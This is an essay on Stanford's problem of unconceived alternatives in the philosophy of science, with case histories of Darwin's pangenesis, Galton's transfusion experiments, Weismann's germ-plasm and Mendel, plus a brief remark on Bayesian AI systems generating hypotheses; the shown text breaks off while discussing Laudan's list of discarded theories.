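# The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives: The Historical Record and What It Suggests About AI World Models

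## The argument and the terms it uses

The problem of unconceived alternatives is an argument in the philosophy of science about how much of current scientific theory anyone should believe. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford set it out in a paper, *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), and at length in a book, *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory after ruling out every rival they could think of, while a serious rival nobody had yet thought of, an unconceived alternative, fitted the same evidence about as well and later replaced it. If scientists today are in the same position, ruling out the known rivals gives them less reason to believe a theory than it seems to.

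Stanford's opponents are scientific realists, who hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, including what those theories imply about things nobody can observe, such as electrons or the first moments of the universe. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes the version of realism Stanford attacks, on which the central claims of our best theories "must be at least probably and/or approximately true". A realist can therefore admit plenty of error in current science, but cannot easily admit that there is probably a quite different theory, equally well supported, that nobody has thought of yet.

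### Eliminative inference

A householder finds a large paw print in a flower bed. A dog could have made it, or a fox, or a cat. Foxes and cats leave smaller prints, so it was a dog. This is eliminative inference: accepting a hypothesis because the rivals under consideration have dropped out. Mechanics and doctors reason this way all day. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, writes out its logical form:

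- H1 or H2 or … or Hn is true.
- H2, …, Hn are all false.
- Therefore H1 is true.

The logic is valid, and the householder may eliminate the alternatives correctly, but the list in the first line may be incomplete. Malavolta e Silva (2022), in *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction*, imagines that wolves have moved into the city and that the householder has never conceived of this possibility, so the list omits wolves. Malavolta e Silva adds that the inference is unreliable even if a dog did make the print, because the householder would have reached the same answer had it been a wolf.

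The method leads to the truth only if the true hypothesis is among those considered. Nobody can check that directly, because checking would mean already knowing the answer. Stanford therefore holds that eliminative inference is reliable only when we can be reasonably sure that we have considered all the likely, plausible or reasonable alternatives before we start eliminating them. He grants that people often meet this condition in ordinary life. Most householders, for example, know what walks through their gardens. But someone who knows nothing about computers, to take another of Malavolta e Silva's examples, cannot use elimination to find out why a computer has stopped working, because they cannot list the possible causes. Stanford thinks that scientists working on the most basic questions about nature are closer to this second case than they realise.

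### Duhem's doubt and Sklar's distinction

John Stuart Mill raised this worry before Stanford, in the nineteenth century. He warned against accepting a hypothesis as probably true merely because it accounts for all the known phenomena. Two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both do so, he wrote, and there are probably a thousand more that our minds are not equipped to conceive.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, historian and philosopher of science, gave the doubt its best-known form in the early twentieth century. His example was a contest between two theories of light. On the particle theory, light is a stream of fast projectiles and should travel faster in water than in air. On the wave theory, it is a vibration in a medium and should travel faster in air. The physicist Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light travels faster in air, which many took as proof of the wave theory.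 Duhem objected that the result showed only that at least one of a whole group of assumptions was false, not which one. He also argued that even if the experiment had refuted the particle theory, it would not have proved the wave theory. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true, but two hypotheses in physics may not be the only possibilities. "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Duhem asked. Physicists now accept a quantum mechanical account of light, which is neither of the two theories that Foucault tested.

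Stanford's argument depends on a distinction that the American philosopher Lawrence Sklar drew in 1975. Evidence underdetermines a choice between theories when it is not enough to settle it. Underdetermination is *transient* if current evidence does not settle the choice but later evidence may, and *radical* if no possible evidence could. Vogel (1992), in *Sklar on Methodological Conservatism*, gives an example of the transient kind. A physicist finds noise in the signal reaching a measuring device. Its pattern suggests fluctuations in the magnetic field, and the physicist, who can think of no other explanation, believes that they are the cause. Later the physicist realizes that a mechanical vibration in the equipment would produce the same pattern, and that there is no more reason to suspect one than the other. Although no new data have come in, the physicist ought to stop believing the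 original explanation until a further test distinguishes between the two.

For a long time, philosophers mostly debated radical underdetermination, which involves empirically equivalent theories, those that make exactly the same predictions. In the standard example, from Bas van Fraassen, Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed, so no measurement could tell these versions apart. Philosophers disputed whether every theory has an empirically equivalent rival. In his 2001 paper, Stanford proposed dropping that dispute. He argued that transient underdetermination is threatening enough if it recurs, meaning that whenever we ask whether to believe a theory, there is probably at least one distinct rival that the evidence available at the time supports about as well.

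Sklar had assumed that there were vast numbers of respectable hypotheses nobody had yet thought of, and Stanford criticises him for offering no argument. On the realist side, Philip Kitcher asked for an actual rival before he would consider giving up any confidence in a theory. Stanford half agrees with Kitcher. He accepts that the bare possibility of a rival is no reason for doubt, but instead of naming one, he looks to the history of science for evidence that unnamed rivals exist.

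### The premises and the conclusion

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Scientists accept many of their fundamental theories by eliminative inference.
2. Eliminative inference is reliable only if those who use it can be reasonably sure that they have considered all the serious alternatives.
3. In field after field, past scientists accepted a fundamental theory without having conceived of serious, distinct alternatives that the evidence of the time supported about as well, and that later scientists went on to adopt.
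4. Present scientists are probably no better at exhausting the alternatives in such fields, so there are probably unconceived alternatives to today's fundamental theories too.
5. Therefore scientists' eliminative inferences to those theories are unreliable, and we should not believe the theories on the strength of them.

Premise 2 restates Duhem's doubt as a rule. Stanford calls the step from 3 to 4 the new induction. It is an ordinary induction from past cases to present ones, and in his own survey, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (named after the university), he concedes that history can supply only fallible evidence for it. Most critics attack this step, arguing that science today is far larger and better organised than it was. The evidence for premise 3 includes the succession of theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton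 to the present, though Stanford's detailed cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity.

The argument depends on what premise 3 counts as an alternative, and Stanford sets three conditions. The rival must be *scientifically serious*. It must be *fundamentally distinct* from the accepted theory, because a rival that differed only in a decimal place would leave the accepted theory approximately true, and realists claim no more than that. And the evidence available *when the theory was accepted* must support the rival about as well. The usual example is general relativity, which accounts for all the data Newton had, though nobody conceived of it until the early twentieth century. The two theories are not equivalent, and a slow drift in Mercury's orbit eventually favoured Einstein's, but that evidence played no part in Newton's day.

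The third condition is the least clear. Stanford sometimes asks for equal support and sometimes, as in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), only for "reasonably" good confirmation. Frost-Arnold, following P. D. Magnus and Juha Saatsi, denies that general relativity meets the stricter standard. On this view, the evidence in 1750 favoured Newton, because nothing then known suggested that the laws of motion were drastically different at scales no one could then investigate. Malavolta e Silva points out that Stanford also never settles whether a rival counts as "serious" by the judgement of the scientists of the time or by ours. In practice, Stanford counts the rivals in his examples as plausible because later scientific communities accepted them.

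That test also excludes sceptical fantasies. Descartes imagined an all-powerful demon who feeds us false experiences, and philosophers have constructed similar rivals to scientific theories, such as the hypothesis that the world obeys our theory when someone is looking and another theory when no one is. These rivals fit all the evidence, but no scientist will ever adopt them. More importantly, the demon hypothesis gives us as much reason to doubt that there is a table in the room as to doubt quantum mechanics. If demons were the only unconsidered alternatives, science would have no special problem. Stanford wants a doubt that applies to some scientific beliefs but not to most everyday ones, and only rivals of the kind that scientists actually adopt can provide it.

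### The pessimistic induction

Stanford's argument resembles an earlier one, the pessimistic induction, which philosophers mostly associate with Larry Laudan. In 1981 Laudan listed theories that had been successful even though the things they described, such as caloric (the supposed fluid of heat), do not exist. The argument is that today's successful theories are probably false, because many earlier successful theories proved false. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes Stanford's problem as a version of underdetermination combined with a historical argument of the same form as Laudan's.

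Laudan generalises from the failures of past theories. Realists can reply that today's theories are more precise, cover more ground and predict far better than the discarded ones, so the old failures may be a poor guide to them. Stanford generalises instead from past scientists' failure to conceive of alternatives. He argues that, however much better general relativity is than the caloric theory, it is much less plausible that today's scientists are so much more imaginative than Newton or Darwin that they can now think of all the possibilities.

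The two arguments also draw on different cases. Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer, considered the hypothesis that the Earth rotates and rejected it on what he took to be good evidence. Frost-Arnold observes that this episode supports the pessimistic induction, because Ptolemy's astronomy was false, but not the new induction, because Ptolemy had thought of the alternative. Stanford presents his argument as bringing out what was most compelling in the older one. Frost-Arnold replies that it omits some of the best historical evidence, which seems right for cases like Ptolemy's, where someone considers the true hypothesis but misjudges it.

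### What Stanford would have us believe

The conclusion applies to fundamental theories about parts of nature remote from us, mostly parts that no one can observe. In *Stanford*, a seminar handout on the book, Marshall (2021) lists some of the beliefs at stake: that nothing travels faster than light, that atoms bond by sharing or transferring electrons, and that spiders and humans have a common ancestor. Stanford does believe in some unobservable things, such as microscopic organisms, because the evidence for them does not rest on elimination alone. He trusts elimination much less than what he calls projective inference, which extends a pattern found in examined cases to unexamined ones.

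Stanford recommends replacing belief with a form of instrumentalism, the view that a theory can be an excellent tool without being true. Engineers plan space flights with Newtonian mechanics although they know it is strictly false. Stanford would have us treat our best current theories the same way, using them with confidence for prediction and intervention, and believing what they imply about things we can access in some other way, chiefly through the senses.

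Frost-Arnold doubts that this position is stable. If the "other ways" include instruments and further theories, Stanford must believe any claim on which two independent lines of theoretical reasoning agree, as many realists already do. If the senses are the only other way, he ends up with van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, on which accepting a theory means believing only what it implies about observable things. It is then hard to see how he can believe in microbes. This objection concerns Stanford's replacement for realism, so his argument against realism could survive it.

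### Putting numbers on hypotheses

Elimination is all or nothing, whereas evidence usually makes a hypothesis more or less probable. Bayes' rule is the standard way of handling degrees. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E).

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E given H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence.

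Suppose the householder considers only a dog and a fox, and gives them priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that 30% of dog prints and 1% of fox prints are as large as the one in the flower bed. Prior times likelihood is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the dog and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for the fox. P(E) is the sum of these products, 0.242. Dividing each product by P(E) gives a posterior of about 0.99 for the dog and 0.01 for the fox.

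That division makes the posteriors add up to one, but the sum does not include a wolf, so the dog hypothesis gets 99 per cent even if a wolf left the print. The householder could add a *catch-all hypothesis*, the claim that none of the stated hypotheses is true, but would then have to say how likely something else would be to leave a print of this size, which depends on what that something is. Leaving out the catch-all amounts to assuming *realizability*, which means that the true hypothesis is among those with a prior above zero. If that assumption is wrong, Bayes' rule cannot correct it, because a prior of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

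The rule also does not specify where the list comes from. The *proposal mechanism* is the process that produces the hypotheses to be scored. For the householder it is a memory of local animals, and in Stanford's history it is the imagination of scientists. The mechanism's *hypothesis coverage* is the share of the hypotheses deserving serious weight that it produces. In these terms, Premise 3 is that scientists' coverage of fundamental theories has been poor.

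Some AI researchers want to build systems that use Bayesian inference to weigh explanations, such as the Scientist AI proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero. A posterior divides probability among a set of hypotheses, and in such a system a trained neural network would generate those hypotheses. How reliable the system's probabilities are therefore depends on whether the network can generate the kinds of hypotheses that the scientists Stanford studied could not conceive.

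## Case histories: Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

Premise 3 is a claim about what scientists failed to think of, so establishing it requires reading what they wrote and finding that a serious rival was missing from their thinking. A list of discarded theories is not enough. Stanford does this reading for three men who asked, between the 1860s and the 1890s, why offspring resemble their parents: Charles Darwin, his cousin Francis Galton, and the German zoologist August Weismann. Using heredity was new, since philosophers have usually argued about realism with examples from physics, as Brigandt (2007) notes in *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp*. Darwin's case matters most to the argument, and Stanford devotes a separate article to it, *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006).

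### Darwin's pangenesis

Natural selection needs variations that offspring can inherit, but when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, he had no account of how inheritance worked. He offered one, the "provisional hypothesis of pangenesis", in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* in 1868.

The biologist George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's, broke the hypothesis down into seven assumptions in 1893. The main steps in Romanes's *An Examination of Weismannism* are these:

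1. Every cell in the body, at every stage of life, throws off minute particles called gemmules.
2. The gemmules spread through the body and multiply by dividing.
3. They attract one another and collect in the reproductive organs, so that an egg or a sperm is a packet of gemmules from all over the body.
4. In the offspring, gemmules grow in the proper order into cells like the ones they came from.
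5. Many gemmules stay dormant and pass to later generations.

Darwin proposed pangenesis to explain a wide range of facts with one mechanism. In this theory, children resemble their parents because their cells grow from gemmules, particles that their parents' cells shed. A trait can skip generations because gemmules can lie dormant, and some animals regrow a lost limb because the right gemmules gather at the wound. Darwin also believed, like most naturalists of his day, that a parent could pass on changes acquired during life, such as the effects of using or not using an organ. Pangenesis explains this easily, since an altered organ would shed altered gemmules.

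Darwin defended the individual steps of pangenesis by analogy. For example, he argued that because a piece of begonia leaf can grow into a whole plant, the material that forms a plant must be present throughout it. He stressed in public that the hypothesis was provisional, but he was much surer in private. The Darwin Correspondence Project quotes a letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker in which Darwin feared that pangenesis was "still-born" but felt certain that it would reappear under another name. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, told Darwin that he would keep the hypothesis until a better one replaced it, "and that I think hardly possible".

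Stanford argues that Darwin never conceived of a whole class of better alternatives to pangenesis, common-cause theories. Two photographs may look alike because one is a photograph of the other, or because both are prints from the same negative. Pangenesis gives the first kind of explanation, since it holds that the parent's body produces the material that produces the child's body. Common-cause theories, which include modern genetics, give the second kind. They hold that parent and child resemble each other because both bodies grew from the same hereditary material, which the parent's body houses and passes on but does not produce.

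The text of *Variation* supports Stanford. Darwin wrote there that, strictly speaking, "the cells themselves throughout the body" generate a new organism, rather than the reproductive elements or the buds. He presents this as a consequence of his view and does not weigh it against another. *Darwin on Variation and Heredity* (Winther, 2000) helps to explain why. Darwin saw heredity as a process of development, not transmission. Someone who thinks of reproduction as a kind of growth will naturally look for its source in the growing body.

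### Galton's rabbits

Galton set out to test pangenesis at the end of 1869. He reasoned that if gemmules spread through the body, they must travel in the blood, so a transfusion should carry one breed's gemmules into another. He chose silver-grey rabbits, a breed that reliably produces silver-grey young, gave them blood from rabbits of other colours, and mated them. Mongrel offspring would be strong evidence for Darwin's theory.

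The letters in Darwin's *Correspondence with Francis Galton* (1924), which the statistician Karl Pearson edited with a commentary, record Galton's transfusion experiments almost litter by litter. In the first operations Galton replaced only about an eighth of each rabbit's blood, and the young were ordinary silver greys. He then removed the fibrin, the protein that makes blood clot, which let him transfuse more. One young rabbit had a white forefoot, and Galton wrote to Darwin, "Good rabbit news!" But females he had mated with heavily transfused bucks failed to conceive, and he began to wonder whether the reproductive particles were in the fibrin he was throwing away.

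To test Darwin's hypothesis of pangenesis, Galton joined the neck arteries of pairs of rabbits so that whole blood flowed from each into the other. He bred 88 young in 13 litters from these animals and found no sign of a change of breed. On 30 March 1871 he told the Royal Society that pangenesis, as he had interpreted it, was incorrect.

Darwin replied in *Nature* that he had "not said one word about the blood", and pointed out that plants and single-celled animals inherit traits but have no blood. But he had known about the experiments for over a year and had sent Galton suggestions for them. His book had also described gemmules as circulating freely, and mentioned "the steady circulation of fluids" as a reason to think they could spread. He removed both phrases from later editions, and admitted in a footnote that he would have expected to find gemmules in the blood. Galton answered with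 good humour, comparing himself to a monkey who hears his leader's cry, runs off to look for a hyena, and learns on his return that the cry meant a leopard.

As Duhem argued of experiments in general, Galton's tested several assumptions together. He had assumed that gemmules exist, that the blood carries them, and that they survive there long enough to reach the reproductive organs. Darwin gave up the assumption about blood but kept the gemmules, and Galton himself had raised a doubt about their survival. Galton continued the experiments for two more generations, with Darwin boarding some of the rabbits at his house in Kent, and still no mongrels appeared. By November 1872 Darwin thought there would be no need to go on if the next generation bred as true as the others. The experiments made pangenesis less probable, but even a conclusive refutation would not have supplied an alternative theory.

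### Galton's stirp

Galton had an alternative theory. Pearson finds its outline in Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869), and Galton developed it in a paper of 1872 and in "A Theory of Heredity" (1875). He coined the word *stirp* for the sum of the hereditary particles, or germs, in a newly fertilised egg.

On Galton's theory, a stirp holds far more germs than the body uses. He inferred this from the fact that people pass on ancestral peculiarities they do not have themselves. The germs for those peculiarities must have been in their stirp without developing. The germs compete for places, and the winners build the body. The rest stay latent, multiply, and form that person's own eggs or sperm, so the next stirp descends from the germs that did not build the body.

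This is a common-cause theory. In a letter to Darwin of 3 November 1875, Galton wrote that the relation between parent and child is more like the relation between a nation's representative government and its colonists' representative government than the relation between the nation and its colonists. Each government is a sample of its people, and the two governments resemble each other because the peoples are related. He then listed two ways he differed from Darwin. He held that the reproductive elements form as early as any other part of the body, instead of gathering from circulating particles, and that the parent's bodily structure is of "very secondary importance".

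The theory explained many of the same facts as pangenesis, and some new ones. On this account, a disease might skip a generation because an outbreak uses up most of its germs, and the few left over need a generation to multiply. Very gifted parents might have ordinary children for the same reason. Lost parts grow back because stray germs of every kind lodge all over the body. Organisms have two parents because a double supply of germs makes it less likely that a necessary one will be missing.

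Galton dismissed most reports of inherited acquired changes as weak evidence or coincidence. When parents and offspring did change together, he usually attributed it to a shared influence. A hot climate, for instance, might act directly on the germs in the reproductive organs as well as on those building the parent's coat. To explain the few remaining cases, he allowed that the body occasionally sheds germs that reach the reproductive elements, which is pangenesis on a very small scale. *The Science of Life*, an 1899 history of biology, quotes his verdict that acquired modifications are "barely, if at all, inherited".

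Galton therefore had the idea that Stanford says Darwin lacked, but he missed another. He thought that a body uses up its germs. In his view, a germ that has developed is passive and nearly sterile, and if too many of one kind develop, few remain for the children. Nothing in his letters to Darwin suggests he considered that hereditary material might direct the building of a body and remain intact, so that the same material could shape the parent and also pass to the child. Stanford centres his case against Weismann on the same omission.

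### Did Darwin miss the common cause or reject it?

A rival idea can be absent from an argument because the author never thought of it, or because the author dismissed it without saying so. Only the first case supports premise 3. The documents sometimes show which happened. People who have rejected an idea can usually state it and give a reason against it, whereas those who never had it tend to misread it when someone explains it, because they translate it into the terms of their own theory. Dates also matter, because a person may meet an idea after committing to its rival.

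Darwin read a proof of Galton's 1875 paper and wrote on 7 November that he could not fully grasp the points on which they differed, only "here and there conjecture" them. Three days later he still could not say what "developed", "sterile" and "fertile" germs were. In December, after his son George had explained the dispute to him, he sent Galton an objection. When two plants are crossed, he wrote, every part of the hybrid is often intermediate between the parents, down to the hairs, and the hybrid's buds reproduce this intermediate character by the million without involving the reproductive organs. He therefore could not doubt that every unit of the hybrid "sends forth hybridised gemmules".

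Darwin's objection is circular. If the hybrid's stem and buds both grow from the same mixture of germs, both will be intermediate, and neither has to send anything to the other. Galton replied in roughly this way, saying that any theory of hereditary particles could explain the case equally well. The exchange is good evidence for Stanford's reading because, seven years after publishing pangenesis and while responding to a rival theory, Darwin still argued as if material had to come from the cells it resembled.

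Galton's paper was hard to follow. Darwin found it puzzling and reported that a clear-headed member of his family did too, but Wallace understood it. In March 1876 he told Galton that the theory was "a decided improvement on Darwin's", though he had earlier thought an improvement hardly possible.

A more serious reason for Darwin's resistance was that he accepted the experiments of the physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, who reported that guinea pigs passed on the effects of nerve injuries. In the same letter of 7 November, Darwin wrote that new cases had left him with "not a shadow of doubt" about this. Anyone who believes that acquired changes are often inherited has a reason to prefer pangenesis, even if they have thought of alternatives. Pearson worried that pangenesis could explain so many supposed facts, including false ones, that it blocked the way to a simpler theory that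 could explain only the true ones.

This bears on Stanford's third condition, that the evidence of the time must support the rival about as well as the accepted theory. Novick and Scholl, two philosophers of biology, agree with him that a common-cause theory could have explained the facts equally well. That seems right for family resemblance, regrowth and skipped generations. But pangenesis had an advantage in explaining acquired characters, as most people then understood the evidence, and Galton had to explain away most of that evidence before his theory could do as well.

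Romanes directly contradicts Stanford. He says he had long conversations with Darwin on the subject from 1874 and, under Darwin's guidance, spent more than five years on experiments, all of which failed. Weismann later used the name "continuity of the germ-plasm" for the idea that hereditary material passes from generation to generation without coming from the body. Romanes concludes from his work with Darwin that this idea "was present to Darwin's mind" as a logical possibility Darwin hoped to exclude, and adds that an attentive reader could gather as much from the chapter on pangenesis.

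This testimony has weaknesses. Romanes was writing almost twenty years later, and was arguing that British biologists had raised Weismann's question first. The conversations began two years after Galton's 1872 paper, which Darwin had read and commented on, so they cannot be evidence of what Darwin had conceived of in 1868. Someone can also ask whether acquired changes are inherited without having a theory of why children resemble their parents if such changes are not inherited.

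The surviving papers do not completely settle the matter, because most of Darwin's side of the correspondence about the first rabbit experiments is lost and people do not write down everything they consider. But premise 3 concerns the time when a scientist adopts a theory, and for 1868 the documents support Stanford. Darwin committed himself to pangenesis that year and left no clear statement of the common-cause idea, even to dismiss it. From 1872 onwards, it is more accurate to say that he had met the idea, partly understood it, and rejected it partly on evidence that later proved bad.

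### Weismann's germ-plasm

Weismann took up the same question about ten years after Galton, apparently without knowing of his work, and gave a more radical answer. Romanes describes Weismann's theory and Darwin's as the two logical extremes, with all the others between them.

Weismann began from the difference between traits an individual is born with and traits it acquires. Biologists before him knew that a malformed finger was much more likely to be inherited if the parent was born with it than if an accident caused it, but they mostly took this to be a difference of degree. Weismann said there was no evidence that any acquired trait was inherited, and he built a theory in which such inheritance was impossible.

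Weismann reasoned that the living substance of a single-celled organism is potentially immortal, because the organism reproduces by splitting in two and nothing dies. In multicellular animals and plants, he argued, the body dies, but a line of reproductive substance, which he called the *germ-plasm*, continues unbroken from each generation to the next. In his view, bodies grow out of the germ-plasm and do not feed back into it, so a change to the body cannot be passed to offspring. He explained death itself by natural selection, which he thought favoured species whose worn-out individuals made room for fresh ones once organisms reproduced sexually.

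Weismann still had to explain why one cell of an embryo becomes muscle and another nerve when both descend from the same fertilised egg. He proposed that the cells receive different hereditary material. In his theory, the germ-plasm contains units that determine the various parts of the body, and as the embryo's cells divide they share out these units until each kind of cell has only its own. A complete set must therefore be kept in reserve from the start for the next generation. In *The Germ-Plasm* (1892) he reported that he had tried to work out other theories, in which the parts of the body are not laid down beforehand, and had convinced himself that they were impossible.

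Stanford says Weismann did not conceive of the possibility that the germ-plasm is not used up in development. Today's biologists believe that nearly every cell contains a complete copy of the DNA, and that cells differ because they use different parts of it. Weismann thought that cells divide the hereditary material among themselves, but each cell can use it more like a set of instructions, without depleting it. If he had seriously considered this possibility, the variety of cells would no longer have been a strong reason to conclude that the germ-plasm is divided among them.

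Weismann's case is less clear than Darwin's. In 1889 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries suggested that every cell nucleus holds the full set of hereditary particles, and that only some of them become active in a given cell. Weismann discussed this theory in *The Germ-Plasm*, so he had read a version of the missing idea. At most, he failed to see how far it could be developed.

Realists put special trust in theories that correctly predict something new. Stanford also cites the germ-plasm theory as one that made such a prediction despite being wrong in fundamental ways. Weismann inferred from it that reproductive cells must halve their hereditary material before they fuse, and microscopists confirmed that they do. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Belgian embryologist Édouard van Beneden had already observed the halving, and biologists still accept the part of the theory that required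 it.

### Whether biologists believed these theories

Even if Stanford is right about what Darwin failed to conceive of, premise 3 requires that scientists *accepted* the theories in question. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, argue that on the whole they did not. They find Stanford's evidence about Darwin's private confidence compelling, but object that most of Darwin's colleagues never shared that confidence.

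The critic George Henry Lewes, who admired natural selection, granted in 1868 that pangenesis brought more facts together than any earlier attempt, but he refused to believe it because every element was an unproved inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in it: the existence of gemmules, their two kinds of affinity, and their power to multiply. Darwin called Delpino's critique the best he had seen. Other critics were harsher. In May 1871 the physician Lionel Beale complained in *Nature* that gemmules were imaginary and that nobody could prove or disprove them. Galton wrote to Darwin at once to say that he had no part in Beale's criticism.

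Novick and Scholl see a common standard behind these complaints, which philosophers since Newton's time have called the *vera causa* ideal, from the Latin for "true cause". Scientists should first show, on independent grounds, that a cause exists and that it can produce effects of the relevant kind. Only then may they argue that it is responsible for a particular case because it explains that case best. Pangenesis failed at the first step, and a later generation thought the germ-plasm did too. The geneticist Arend Hagedoorn wrote in 1911 that Weismann's theory certainly fitted the facts, but that its living particles had been "invented simply to admit of this explanation".

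Novick and Scholl argue that twentieth-century geneticists did better because they found ways to meet the standard. Their best example is Calvin Bridges's work on fruit flies. A white-eyed mother and a red-eyed father normally have red-eyed daughters and white-eyed sons, but occasionally a white-eyed daughter or a red-eyed son appears. Bridges proposed that in these cases the mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate, so that one egg received both and another received none. A daughter from the first kind of egg would have both X chromosomes from her mother, and a son from the second would have only his father's. Under the microscope, the exceptional daughters did have the extra chromosome that Bridges's explanation required.

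The chromosome theory had already explained many things without convincing everyone. Novick and Scholl argue that the new evidence was different because it worked as a natural experiment. The exceptional flies and their ordinary siblings had the same parents but differed in where their X chromosome came from, so the chromosome had to be the cause of the difference between them.

The same standard applied in the long argument over DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that DNA from one strain of pneumonia bacteria could give another strain a heritable new trait, the ability to grow a protective capsule. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. Avery's group then found that an enzyme that destroys DNA also destroyed the effect, and later extracts contained no more than 0.02 per cent protein. In 1952 the biologist Daniel Mazia was still cautious. So little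 was known about the chemistry of the nucleus, he wrote, that "we are scarcely in a position to formulate the alternatives". Stanford raised essentially the same worry half a century later.

Novick and Scholl do not claim that unconceived alternatives disappear under this standard. Two years after Mazia's warning, a sceptic named Cooper suggested that the DNA might only be protecting an active protein, which the enzyme then exposed to damage. But the remaining possibilities are narrower, and experimenters know how to look for them. Extracted DNA would still transform bacteria even if everyone were wrong about how. The further claim, that a known cause accounts for everything of a certain kind, remains vulnerable. Biologists who took DNA to be the sole basis of heredity have since had to accept other inherited influences on how cells use it.

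This objection seriously weakens the Darwin case. If most biologists regarded pangenesis as an interesting guess, they did not make the mistake that premise 3 describes, though Darwin may have. Whether a community has failed whenever its leading members fail is a separate question. But Lewes's and Delpino's objections do not show that anyone had thought of the alternative. Both men avoided believing a false theory by objecting that gemmules had no independent support, but neither proposed that parent and child might share a common stock of material.

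### Mendel's neglected paper

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno in the Czech Republic), had come closer. In 1866 he published the results of crossing varieties of peas. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the hybrid seeds were round. When the hybrids fertilised themselves, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio close to three to one.

Mendel explained the ratio by supposing that a hybrid makes two kinds of reproductive cell in equal numbers, one carrying the round character and the other the wrinkled. If they combine at random, a quarter of the offspring get round from both parents (½ × ½), a quarter get wrinkled from both, and half get one of each. Those with one of each look round, so three quarters of the offspring look round. On this account, a plant's appearance does not determine what it passes on. Half of a round hybrid's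 reproductive cells carry the wrinkled character, although no part of its own seed was wrinkled.

Hardly anyone used Mendel's 1866 paper until biologists rediscovered it in 1900. Darwin published pangenesis two years after the paper appeared, and Galton and Weismann built their theories while it was available in libraries. According to the essay *Chimps and Bulldogs* in the London Review of Books, biologists lacked an adequate explanation of inherited variation until they had absorbed Mendel's work.

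Mendel's theory was not an unconceived alternative after 1866, as this argument defines the term, because Mendel had conceived of it. Other scientists overlooked it. The effect on a scientist choosing between theories is much the same, since he can't consider a rival in a journal he hasn't read any more than one nobody has invented. But the remedies are different. More imagination would have helped Darwin in 1868 if nobody had had the idea, whereas a better way of finding and recognising other people's ideas might have been enough if Mendel already had it. Mendel may not have had all of it. The historian Robert Olby has argued that he was studying how hybrids behave, not offering a general theory of heredity, in which case his readers would have had to supply part of the idea themselves.

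Galton came close to Mendel's idea in a letter to Darwin of 19 December 1875, answering Darwin's objection about hybrid plants. He imagined a grey hybrid of a black form and a white one, in which each small unit of tissue grew from two particles, each either black or white. A quarter of the units would then be white, a quarter black and half grey. Mendel had found the same proportions, but among offspring rather than within a single organism. Galton told Darwin that the idea was an old one of his, "not yet discarded and not yet worked out".

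## Counting replaced theories: lists, samples and the growth of science

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stanford as saying that scientists have repeatedly missed serious rivals to their theories "in virtually every scientific field". The examples of three scientists who worked on heredity cannot establish a claim that broad. Philosophers have collected examples and counted randomly drawn cases, but mostly to find out how often scientists abandon successful theories. The counts are only indirect evidence of how often scientists fail to think of a rival.

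### Laudan's list and Stanford's

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, called a theory successful if it had worked well, which meant explaining a broad range of things and leading to predictions that turned out right. He then named twelve theories that he judged successful, although their central terms, as far as we can now tell, refer to nothing:

- the crystalline spheres that carried the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy
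- the humoral theory of medicine, which blamed disease on an imbalance of bodily fluids
- the effluvial theory of static electricity, on which charged bodies give off fine matter
- catastrophist geology, with its worldwide flood
- the phlogiston theory, on which burning things release a substance called phlogiston
- the caloric theory of heat
- the vibratory theory of heat
- vital force theories in physiology
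- the electromagnetic ether
- the optical ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel
- circular inertia, the idea that undisturbed bodies keep moving in circles
- spontaneous generation, the idea that living things arise from non-living matter

Laudan thought he could extend the list indefinitely. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory that we still take to describe real things, one could find half a dozen that we do not. His best case is the optical ether. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory of light implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre that nobody expected, and experimenters found it. Laudan also cites James Clerk Maxwell's remark that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

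In *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Stanford lists successions of theories. The physics entries include theories of motion from Aristotle onwards, the change from particles of light to waves and then to quantum mechanics, and the change from caloric to thermodynamics. In chemistry, phlogiston was replaced by Lavoisier's oxygen and later by Dalton's atoms. The entries in biology and medicine include successive theories of heredity, the change from humours to bad air to germs as the cause of disease, and the replacement of Cuvier's fixed species by Darwin's evolving ones.

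The two lists overlap, but Laudan's requires only that a theory was successful and false. Stanford's also requires the conditions of premise 3: nobody had yet conceived of the theory's successor, and the evidence of the time supported the successor about as well as the theory itself.

### Checking the entries on light and heat

Theories of light changed twice, but only one of the changes counts as a case of an unconceived alternative. The switch from particles to waves doesn't count, because physicists who accepted particles already knew about wave theories and thought them worse. Laudan points out that there had been many unsuccessful wave theories before a successful one appeared in the 1820s.

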